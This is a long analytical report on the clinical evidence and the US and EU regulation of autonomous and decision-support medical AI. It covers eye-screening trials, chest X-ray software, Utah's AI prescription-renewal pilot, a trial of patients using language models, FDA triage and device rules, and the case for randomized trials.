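But the study did not show whether more people would have their eyes examined, whether those with a positive result would see a specialist, or whether fewer would go blind. It also did not show what happens to people who have the IDx-DR test instead of seeing an eye doctor, who might notice other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not refer six of them.

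Later products have been evaluated in the same way. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) compared AEYE-DS with expert readers in three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes an observational study of IDx-DR's successor, which works with a cheaper handheld camera.

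### ACCESS: do more people get examined?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. In the AI arm, staff examined participants' eyes with IDx-DR during the clinic visit. In the control arm, participants got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

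All 81 participants in the AI arm completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control arm within six months. The 100% rate is largely due to the trial's design, since participants in the AI arm were examined at the visit where they enrolled. Sparing busy families another trip is still a real advantage, but it comes from having a camera in the clinic. A remote human reader could have examined the same photographs, though the result would have taken longer. Wolf and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods in future studies.

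They also report higher follow-through with AI, 64% against 22%, but these percentages describe different groups. The 64% covers only the 25 participants with a positive AI result, 16 of whom then saw an eye care provider. The 22% covers the whole control arm, most of whom presumably had healthy eyes and less reason to go. Counting everyone in each arm, 16 of 81 (20%) saw a provider in the AI arm and 18 of 82 (22%) in the control arm.

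The better evidence for AI is that it directed these visits to people more likely to need them. None of the 18 control participants who saw a provider had diabetic eye disease. In the AI arm, a retina specialist reviewed all the photographs as a precaution, because the FDA had not authorized the program for anyone under 22. That review put the program's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 positive results were correct and 15 were false alarms. The trial therefore found about 10 young people with eye disease who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed, but it did not measure whether treatment preserved their sight.

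RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, made a fairer comparison of whether patients attended their referrals. Researchers randomized 275 people whose AI result called for a referral. Half learned this immediately, and the rest waited for a human to grade their photographs. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, against 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it shows the value of a fast result more than of an accurate one.

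### The Bangladesh trial: do specialists see more patients?

Autonomy might also help patients indirectly by freeing specialists' time. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where far more patients arrive than the three retina specialists can see. The researchers randomized 105 clinic days to AI or control. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI examination on both kinds of day, but those with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing a specialist only on AI days.

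On AI days, the clinic completed 40% more visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour than on control days (1.59 compared with 1.14). The software alone completed 331 visits, about two-thirds of the 494 in which it could determine the patient's next step.

All of this increase came from visits without a specialist. Specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both AI days (858 in 763 hours) and control days (920 in 819 hours). Whether productivity rose by 40% therefore depends on whether a negative AI result is worth as much as a visit to a specialist. It may be for ruling out diabetic eye disease. Compared with human graders, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9%, which suggests that about six of the 331 people had disease it missed. As a precaution, the researchers advised everyone with a negative result to have a general eye examination in three months.

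The number of treatments did not clearly change, although it might be expected to rise if specialists had more time for people who need treatment. Staff scheduled an average of 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per AI day and 0.70 per control day, a difference that chance could easily explain. The patients whom specialists saw after a positive or unreadable AI result had more severe disease on average, so the software sorted patients as intended. A clinic with fixed appointments would also gain nothing unless it offered the freed slots to other patients. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, is an author of this trial, ACCESS and the 2018 study, so independent trials would be valuable.

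### From a test result to saved sight

Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults tested have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 87%, the software refers 174 of them and misses 26. If 51.5% of those referred attend their appointments, as in Rwanda, about 90 see a specialist and 84 do not. In this rough example, missed appointments would leave more than three times as many people untreated as the software's errors would, so a clinic might help more patients by booking appointments and arranging transport than by buying more accurate software.

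These trials did not measure whether patients who reached a specialist got treatment in time, completed it and kept more of their sight. The evidence that treatment works comes from older trials in people whose disease doctors had found in other ways. It probably also applies to people diagnosed by software, since they have the same disease, although some may have milder cases and less to gain. The case for an autonomous test is therefore strong in places where most people with diabetes have no eye examinations, even without a trial that measures blindness. Where a good screening programme already exists, the software has to be at least as good as the people it replaces, and it may not improve attendance.

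### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality and leaves the others for a radiologist. The evidence for it includes *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), in which Plesner and colleagues ran the software on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and compared the results with the judgment of specialist chest radiologists.

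The software recognized 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. To miss so few, it had to flag most of the normal X-rays too, and it cleared only 120 of 429. It would have reported 130 X-rays by itself, saving radiologists about 9% of the reading. Ten of those 130 (8%) were abnormal, one of them critically so.

The software would replace radiologists only for the 130 X-rays it cleared, so the comparison depends on how many of those ten abnormalities radiologists would have found and whether finding them would have changed treatment. The original hospital reports identified only 72% of all the abnormal X-rays, but that figure doesn't show how many of those ten radiologists would have missed. Researchers could find out what happens to patients who get a false normal report by randomizing clinics and following everyone whose X-ray the software cleared, including those who return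 with symptoms months later.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions. It asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

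The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for a chatbot that renews prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the chatbot is in practice decision support. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it is sent, and in the third, a doctor checks only a random sample. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected full automation soon.

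The early evidence measures agreement with doctors. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Planning urgent care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. In the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reported. Reviewing physicians agreed with its recommendations in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review, according to Yesil's *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (2026).

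These figures are encouraging but don't establish that the system is safe without a doctor. The doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, so automation bias may have raised the rate of agreement. A doctor reviewing the same chat may also miss anything the chatbot failed to ask about. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. If 1,000 renewals passed without a serious incident, that would still be compatible with a true incident rate of about 3 in 1,000, and a doctor approved all of those early renewals.

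In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or less effective treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that patients still had to see a physician regularly. That is reasonable for the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to the third. A doctor's agreement with a renewal on the day it is made can't address that concern. A doctor who agrees that another 90 days of a drug is harmless might still have noticed in an appointment that a different drug would work better.

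Delays in renewal also harm patients, who may run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment. A randomized trial could compare the two risks by offering some patients AI renewals and others the usual route, then measuring days without medicine, hospital visits caused by drugs, and overdue treatment changes. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. Yesil reports that other companies are moving into renewals for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne, where there is no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. In October the state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

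### Language models used directly by patients

Many people ask a general-purpose language model about their symptoms and decide for themselves what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomized trial of 1,298 British adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search.

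Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control arm at choosing a course of action, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control arm.

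Much of the models' advantage disappeared in two steps. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, users gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors learn to ask about details that patients don't think to mention, but the models often didn't.

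The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models gave an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, so users were not much better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the right advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

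The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. The experiment took place in 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Better models might ask more questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better decisions by users. The 94.9% came from complete, well-organized case descriptions, which patients rarely provide.

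The researchers also ran the test with a language model, instead of people, playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore overestimate how well it will work and misjudge where it will fail.

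## How US and European rules define triage, decision support and autonomy

Before selling clinical software in the United States or the European Union, a manufacturer has to state what the software is for. That purpose largely determines which rules apply and what evidence regulators require. For example, the same model for brain bleeds could enter the US market as a triage device that sends alerts, a detection device that marks scans, or a new type of device that reports normal scans by itself. Each would need different evidence.

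### Two meanings of "triage"

The FDA uses "triage" for two kinds of software with very different risks. The wider meaning comes from its guidance on detection software for radiology, issued in July 2012 and revised in September 2022. Under that guidance, a computer-triage device is any system meant to "reduce or eliminate any aspect of clinical care currently provided by a clinician". The FDA's example is a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to look at them.

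The narrower meaning of triage comes from 21 CFR 892.2080, a regulation the FDA created for a stroke alert made by Viz.ai. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) contains the text. The software, known as CADt, may notify chosen clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, but it may not mark or highlight any part of the image or remove a case from the reading queue. Standard care continues in parallel and remains the default for every patient.

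The 2022 revision of the guidance uses both meanings, listing CADt and computer-triage devices as separate exclusions from its scope. The earlier examples fall into quite different groups under the two definitions.

| Use of the software | Computer-triage device (guidance) | CADt (892.2080) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a stroke specialist while the radiologist reads the scan as usual | No | Yes |
| Moves suspicious head scans up the radiologist's list | No | Yes |
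| Removes the second reading of low-scoring mammograms, as in MASAI | Yes, where two readings are normal care | No |
| Reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, as ChestLink does | Yes | No |

A "triage" product cleared by the FDA under 892.2080 can't take normal scans off the list, though a hospital manager who reads the word "triage" might assume that it can. For software that does remove normal scans, the guidance sets no standard of evidence and only advises manufacturers to ask the FDA which route to market and what data they need.

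### Device classes, De Novo and 510(k)

US law puts medical devices in three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that its own product is safe and effective. Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however low its risk.

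The De Novo route lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to place a new type of device in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, the device becomes a predicate, which later products can be compared with. Other manufacturers can then use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The new product may use different technology if the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

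Viz.ai requested De Novo classification for its stroke alert, ContaCT, in September 2017, and the FDA granted it in February 2018. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, took the same route that year with a prospective study of 900 people. The FDA has no general class for autonomous software, so a manufacturer whose product fits no existing type has to request a new classification or seek premarket approval. A US version of ChestLink could not use ContaCT's classification, 892.2080, which excludes software that removes cases from the queue.

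### What Viz.ai had to show

ContaCT analyses CT angiograms, scans in which an injected dye makes the arteries visible. If it finds signs of a blocked large artery in the brain, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. The specialist can preview the images on the phone but has to examine the full versions on a workstation before deciding on care.

Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes Viz.ai's test of ContaCT on 300 stored scans from two US sites. About half the scans showed a blockage. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity was 89.6%. Viz.ai did no reader study, because the software gives clinicians no diagnostic output beyond the alert.

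The company also compared when the software sent its alert with when a radiologist had phoned the specialist. Radiology reports recorded the phone call for only 85 of the 300 scans, and the software had correctly found a blockage in 44 of those. For these 44 patients, the alert came an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan and the phone call 58.7 minutes after. The alert came first for 42 of them.

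This comparison is flawed because the phone calls happened in real care, while the software processed stored scans. It shows how soon a message could reach a specialist's phone, but not how soon the specialist would open it or treatment would begin. It also leaves out the blockages the software missed and about two-thirds of those it found. The FDA acknowledged a possible bias but thought the difference was large enough to outweigh it. The FDA seems right that alerts arrive sooner, but the average of 51 minutes is less certain.

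The FDA relied on published research to connect earlier alerts with better health. One study estimated that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. If treatment began the full 51 minutes sooner, patients would gain about seven months. In the Houston trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, which tested Viz.ai's alerts in real care, treatment began only about 11 minutes sooner, a gain of 47 days by the same estimate. Either gain would be valuable, but a hospital deciding what to pay for the software would want to know which to expect.

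### Is triage low-risk if other patients wait longer?

The FDA concluded that ContaCT had "no major risks" because it works in parallel with standard care. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist still reads the scan as usual. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist dismisses it after a brief look at the images.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for ContaCT because the alert goes to an extra person and the radiologist's queue stays the same. The main doubts are about how clinicians will behave. Stroke teams may take the absence of an alert as a negative result, as the FDA warned in 2022. False alarms would also be more common in practice than in the test set. If one scanned patient in ten had a blockage, about half of the alerts would be false, and specialists might start to answer them more slowly.

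But 892.2080 also covers software that reorders the radiologist's own list. One such product, whose clearance text Innolitics reproduces, flags suspicious screening mammograms so that radiologists can read them first. An unflagged patient's scan then waits behind the flagged ones, so she no longer gets the same care as before. In the queue with 11 scans per hour described earlier, unflagged scans waited 12 minutes longer than they would have without the software. That delay could harm a patient whose brain bleed the software missed.

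The FDA's 2020 order lists the delay to other patients' images among the risks of triage software and relies on testing and labelling to control it. However, the order's example of effective triage is a shorter time to review for the images that the software prioritizes. A manufacturer can meet that standard without measuring how long other patients' images wait for review.

The assumption of low risk is therefore sound when the alert goes to a separate specialist, or when the queue is so short that reordering it hardly matters. It is weakest in a busy department with few radiologists. Manufacturers could estimate the delay with a queueing model that FDA researchers developed, using figures they mostly have already. This would be a modest request, and it would apply to many products. Mastrianni and colleagues reported in 2025 that the FDA had cleared more than 87 AI triage devices.

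### What the special controls require

Under the special controls for CADt, a manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations, document the software, and report how accurate the software is on its own. It must also show that the product provides effective triage. The test set must include enough cases from each important group, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different machines, to estimate performance in that group. The label must list the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, and the situations in which the software may fail.

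These controls address some weaknesses of accuracy studies. A manufacturer can't report only an average for all patients and leave a hospital to guess how the software performs on an older scanner. But the controls don't require a randomized trial, a prospective study or data on patient outcomes. They do require the performance test to use an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness, which seems to give the FDA room to ask for more. For ContaCT, the FDA accepted time to notification.

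### How equivalence passes the standard on

Once ContaCT was on the market, other companies could use it as a predicate. The FDA pointed this out when it announced the decision in 2018. (The same announcement calls ContaCT "clinical decision support software", although the law that exempts some decision support from device rules excludes software that analyses images.)

Later triage products have reached the market on similar evidence. For BriefCase, which looks for air around a collapsed lung, RAPS lists a test on 619 chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. The software took 13.1 seconds to send a notification, which doesn't include the time a radiologist takes to respond. In 2023 the FDA also found Viz AAA, which looks for bulges in the aorta, substantially equivalent to devices already on sale.

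The case for ContaCT was that its alert arrives sooner and that earlier treatment helps people with a stroke. A later manufacturer can repeat the test of speed, but the benefit of earlier treatment does not automatically apply to another disease. A few minutes can matter a great deal when brain tissue is dying but hardly matter for a routine mammogram result. In LungIMPACT, reports came 13 hours sooner without a clear effect on the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. Comparing a new product with its predicate can therefore leave the value of faster reading largely untested.

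There is a good case for relying on equivalence when a trial has already shown that one stroke alert helps patients, because repeating the trial for every competitor would be expensive and add little evidence. But ContaCT had no such trial when it became a predicate. The Houston trial began almost three years later and left the effect on patients' recovery unclear.

### Detection and diagnosis software needs more

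Manufacturers of most newer CADe and CADx products have to show that clinicians read better with the software than without it, usually in a multi-reader, multi-case study where several clinicians interpret the same stored cases both ways. The FDA asks for this because the software's marks or probabilities can change a radiologist's mind about a scan, whereas a triage alert is supposed to affect only when someone looks at the scan.

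CADe manufacturers also test the software alone, and the result depends on what counts as a correct mark. The FDA's guidance lists several possible rules. Suppose the software draws a box 30 millimetres wide around a lung nodule 5 millimetres wide. If a mark is correct whenever its centre lies within the nodule, this box can count as correct. If the overlap must make up at least half of the combined area of box and nodule, the box fails, because the nodule fills only about 3% of it. The guidance advises manufacturers to fix and justify the rule before the test, and to keep the clinicians who set the reference standard out of the reader study.

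A reader study is closer to real care than a test of the software alone, but it is still a laboratory experiment. The older mammography software did well in the laboratory before it disappointed in practice. That software originally needed premarket approval as a class III device. In January 2020, the FDA published the triage regulation and, on the same day, an order moving detection software for mammograms and several other types of image to class II, so newer products can now use the 510(k) route.

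### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers sell new detection, diagnosis and triage products without a 510(k). The FDA (2025) published the proposed conditions in December. A manufacturer of triage software would have needed one earlier triage clearance. For the other products, one clearance for any detection or diagnosis device covered by the petition would have been enough. A company with clearance for software that marks lesions on mammograms could have sold a different program that judges whether lesions are cancerous, without FDA review of the new program.

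The petition would have kept the special controls, so manufacturers would still have had to do accuracy tests and reader studies, but the FDA would not have checked the results before sale. In exchange, manufacturers would have had to monitor their products in use and sell them only to sites that trained their staff.

A similar proposal had already failed. In January 2021, in its last days, the first Trump administration proposed ending 510(k) review for broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software, but the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. This time, the exemption could take effect by default, because the law treats such a petition as granted if the FDA does not answer within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the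 filing date as 22 October, so without an answer the exemption would have taken effect around 20 April 2026.

Harrison.ai argued for the exemption on the grounds that the US process leads manufacturers to sell narrower products there than elsewhere. The company wrote in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) that tools in Sydney and London can detect hundreds of findings, while its own US clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. It also cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. Innolitics (2026) found that other manufacturers, including AZmed and Radiobotics, had reported the same gap between their US and European products.

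These comparisons show that American radiologists have less choice, but not that their patients do worse. A broader product can catch a disease that the doctor was not looking for, but it also has more chances to be wrong. If software checked for 100 conditions with a specificity of 99% for each, a healthy person would get one false alarm on average, and 63% of healthy people would get at least one if the errors were independent. A trial could measure whether the extra findings are worth the extra tests.

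The FDA received 48 comments on the petition. Innolitics classified 20 of them and counted six in support, eight in support with conditions and six opposed. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reported that most comments opposed the petition. Both accounts can be right, because Innolitics covered fewer than half of the comments and counted conditional support separately.

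The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, raised concerns about the exemption but did not flatly oppose it, although Innolitics counted it among the opponents. Its members worried that hospitals would have to do more of the checking without being paid for it, which small practices could hardly afford. The College also noted that exempt products would no longer have public summaries of their 510(k) evidence. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted ten changes, including a public summary for each product, an independent national registry of performance, and a requirement for earlier clearances for the same type of device and a related medical use.

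The College also proposed that if only qualified image readers could use a product, the FDA might accept tests of the software alone instead of reader studies. That would have weakened the evidence, because a test of the software alone cannot show whether it misleads the people using it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

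The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that AI failures can go unnoticed, because a missed finding looks just like a normal result, and that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next. Mammograms and brain scans differ in their physics, their typical flaws and the patients who have them. The RSNA agreed that the current rules are poorly suited to software that changes. It wanted the FDA to strengthen and require predetermined change control plans, which are advance agreements on future updates.

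The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, made the strongest demands for evidence. In its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the Center argued that accuracy does not establish clinical benefit, citing the experience with mammography software. If the FDA allowed exemptions, the Center wanted evidence of meaningful patient outcomes for any tool that influences clinical decisions. The 510(k) route does not require such evidence, so exempt products would, oddly, have faced a higher standard than the ones the FDA reviews.

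The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. The agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. An exemption is lawful only if a 510(k) is unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Among other things, the FDA considers whether users would notice harmful changes in a device before anyone was hurt.

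Carey gives the FDA's main reasons. A clearance shows that one product met the standard, not that its manufacturer would develop the next one well. Detecting a lesion and judging whether it is cancerous are different tasks that need different tests, so experience with one may not carry over to the other. The petition also gave the FDA no way to assess each manufacturer's monitoring plan. And radiologists often can't tell when the software is wrong. If it flags a spot on a mammogram, a biopsy may be the only way to be certain.

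To support its case, the FDA reported that for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis product, every submission it cleared over several years had first been put on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these manufacturers already had a clearance for a similar product. Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the FDA's expectations should be re-examined. The figure fits either view, since the holds might have occurred because manufacturers test badly or because the FDA's demands are unclear or excessive. It would help to know how often the data supplied after a hold led to a lower accuracy estimate or a narrower label. Unless that was rare, the FDA has the better argument, because the petition would have let those products go on sale with the original tests.

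Since the denial, Harrison.ai has backed three proposals from the public comments. The first is that the FDA accept more data from other countries, which is sensible if the patients and scanners are similar. The second is that it count time saved by clinicians as a benefit, which is fair if the manufacturer shows that accuracy has not suffered. The third is that it accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, on the grounds that clinicians routinely check AI recommendations. The trials of decision support give little reason to rely on those checks.

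### Decision support that is not a device

Some decision support needs no FDA review at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took certain software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
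2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyses head scans, mammograms or photographs of the retina always fails the first criterion, no matter how modest its advice is or how well it explains the basis for it. The FDA counts even an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. Software that works from a radiologist's written report, however, can qualify. Similarly, a single blood sugar result in a patient's record is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so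 software that analyses it remains a device.

This boundary made sense for older software but fits language models less well. A doctor can check a reminder about a drug interaction by looking it up but can't see how a model got from millions of pixels to a diagnosis. Language models work from text, so they can pass the first criterion, but their reasoning may be as hard to check as an image model's. Their classification therefore depends largely on the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used, how well it performed in clinical studies, and what information about the patient is missing.

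Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA notes that time pressure also worsens automation bias. The agency lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device, even if the software uses only the medical record. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion, so it also remains a device.

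The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score. Developers therefore had a reason to list several options even when only one was sensible. In new guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January, the FDA kept the general rule but said it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

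For example, a program no longer needs FDA review to estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still regulates programs that predict a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. A program also doesn't need review to recommend a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, unless it analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection.

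The boundary can be hard to apply to a tool like AI Consult, which was tested in Nairobi. It works from the text of the patient's record, so it would pass the first US criterion. But some of its red alerts concern urgent problems, and it is unclear whether a clinician could adequately review the basis for a language model's advice during a short visit. If such a tool did qualify, its developer could sell it without showing the FDA how accurate it was or whether patients recovered.

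Reviewing every guideline reminder would be a poor use of the FDA's time, and many exempt tools carry little risk. But the exemption relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, and they may miss a flaw even when they can review the explanation. In the trial of 44 physicians described earlier, even physicians trained in AI reasoned less accurately when the advice contained planted errors.

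### European rules

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, classifies software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do. EU device law has no separate class for software that reorders a radiologist's list. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for brain bleeds could therefore be in a high class even if it only gives advice.

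For devices in class IIa and above, an independent organization called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence before sale. That evidence includes a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer must justify how much clinical evidence its product needs. Class III devices generally require a clinical investigation, which is a study in people but does not have to be randomized. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a manufacturer may be able to rely on accuracy without showing that patients live longer or recover better. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data.

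The EU's AI Act adds duties for manufacturers of high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs review by a notified body, as most software for diagnosis and treatment does. The Act separately lists systems that triage patients in emergency care as high-risk, a third use of "triage" that concerns people instead of scans. Manufacturers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. This does not appear to require a clinician to review every result, so autonomous software can still be lawful if somebody supervises how it works overall.

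Most of these duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main legal check on clinical AI in Europe.

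## When a randomized trial may not be needed

US and European law generally do not require a randomized trial before a hospital starts using clinical AI. Some critics of stricter rules argue that software changes too fast for trials, that there are too many products to test, or that waiting would harm patients. Others argue that monitoring after release, or older evidence about tests and treatments, can substitute for a trial.

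### Software that changes faster than trials

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional randomized trials are poorly suited to AI. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the developer may have retrained the model. The accepted definition of a disease can also change during a trial, as it did for sepsis in 2016, when new guidelines redefined it around organ failure.

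The complaint that trials are too slow for changing products predates medical AI. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, a 2017 review, observes that a medical test has often changed by the time its trial ends. But some trials are quick. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 patients in about four months and followed each for 14 days. Some products also change less than critics of trials assume. European device rules require a new assessment after a significant change to an algorithm, which may lead manufacturers to freeze their models, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*.

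A new version may also fail to fix the cause of a disappointing result. In LungIMPACT, a more accurate program would not have shortened the waits for scans and appointments after each report.

Updates also carry risks. In a case study in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), AUC differed by up to 0.056 between models trained identically except for the random number used to start their training. Manufacturers that had retrained their devices gave few details of the new data, sometimes no more than "larger database". A hospital can hardly judge from such a description whether an earlier trial still applies. These risks are a reason to test important updates, but they don't justify skipping the first trial.

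### Cost and delay

Nobody could run a large trial for each of the roughly 1,600 AI devices on the FDA's list. But a trial of one product can inform decisions about others that do the same job in the same way, and many low-risk tools need no trial.

Trials also look less expensive when compared with the cost of buying tools that don't work. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a series of breast screening studies and found that a more efficient design would cut enrolment by 46.6% and save over $2.8 million. If cost rises in proportion to enrolment, the series would cost about $6 million with the ordinary design. The United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the older mammography software, which did not improve radiologists' performance in later large studies.

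Delay is a more serious objection where clinicians are scarce, because a person with diabetes and no eye doctor may lose sight while researchers collect data. Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how confident a health service is that the tool helps. Suppose the service expects to use the tool for ten years, and a trial would give it to half the clinics for the first two. If the tool would prevent ten deaths a year across all the clinics, running the trial would lead to ten more deaths than adopting the tool immediately. If the tool would instead cause ten deaths a year and nobody would notice without a trial, the trial would prevent 90 deaths, ten during the trial and 80 afterwards. Assuming the trial gives the right answer, it is worth the delay unless the service is more than 90% sure that the tool helps. A service might be that sure about an eye test for people who would otherwise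 have none, but probably not about a chatbot that replaces appointments.

Places with few clinicians can also be the least similar to those where developers tested the software. Fosset and colleagues describe an eye-screening program that matched specialists on stored photographs but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A small pilot without randomization could reveal such a failure, but it could not show whether the program helped patients keep more of their sight.

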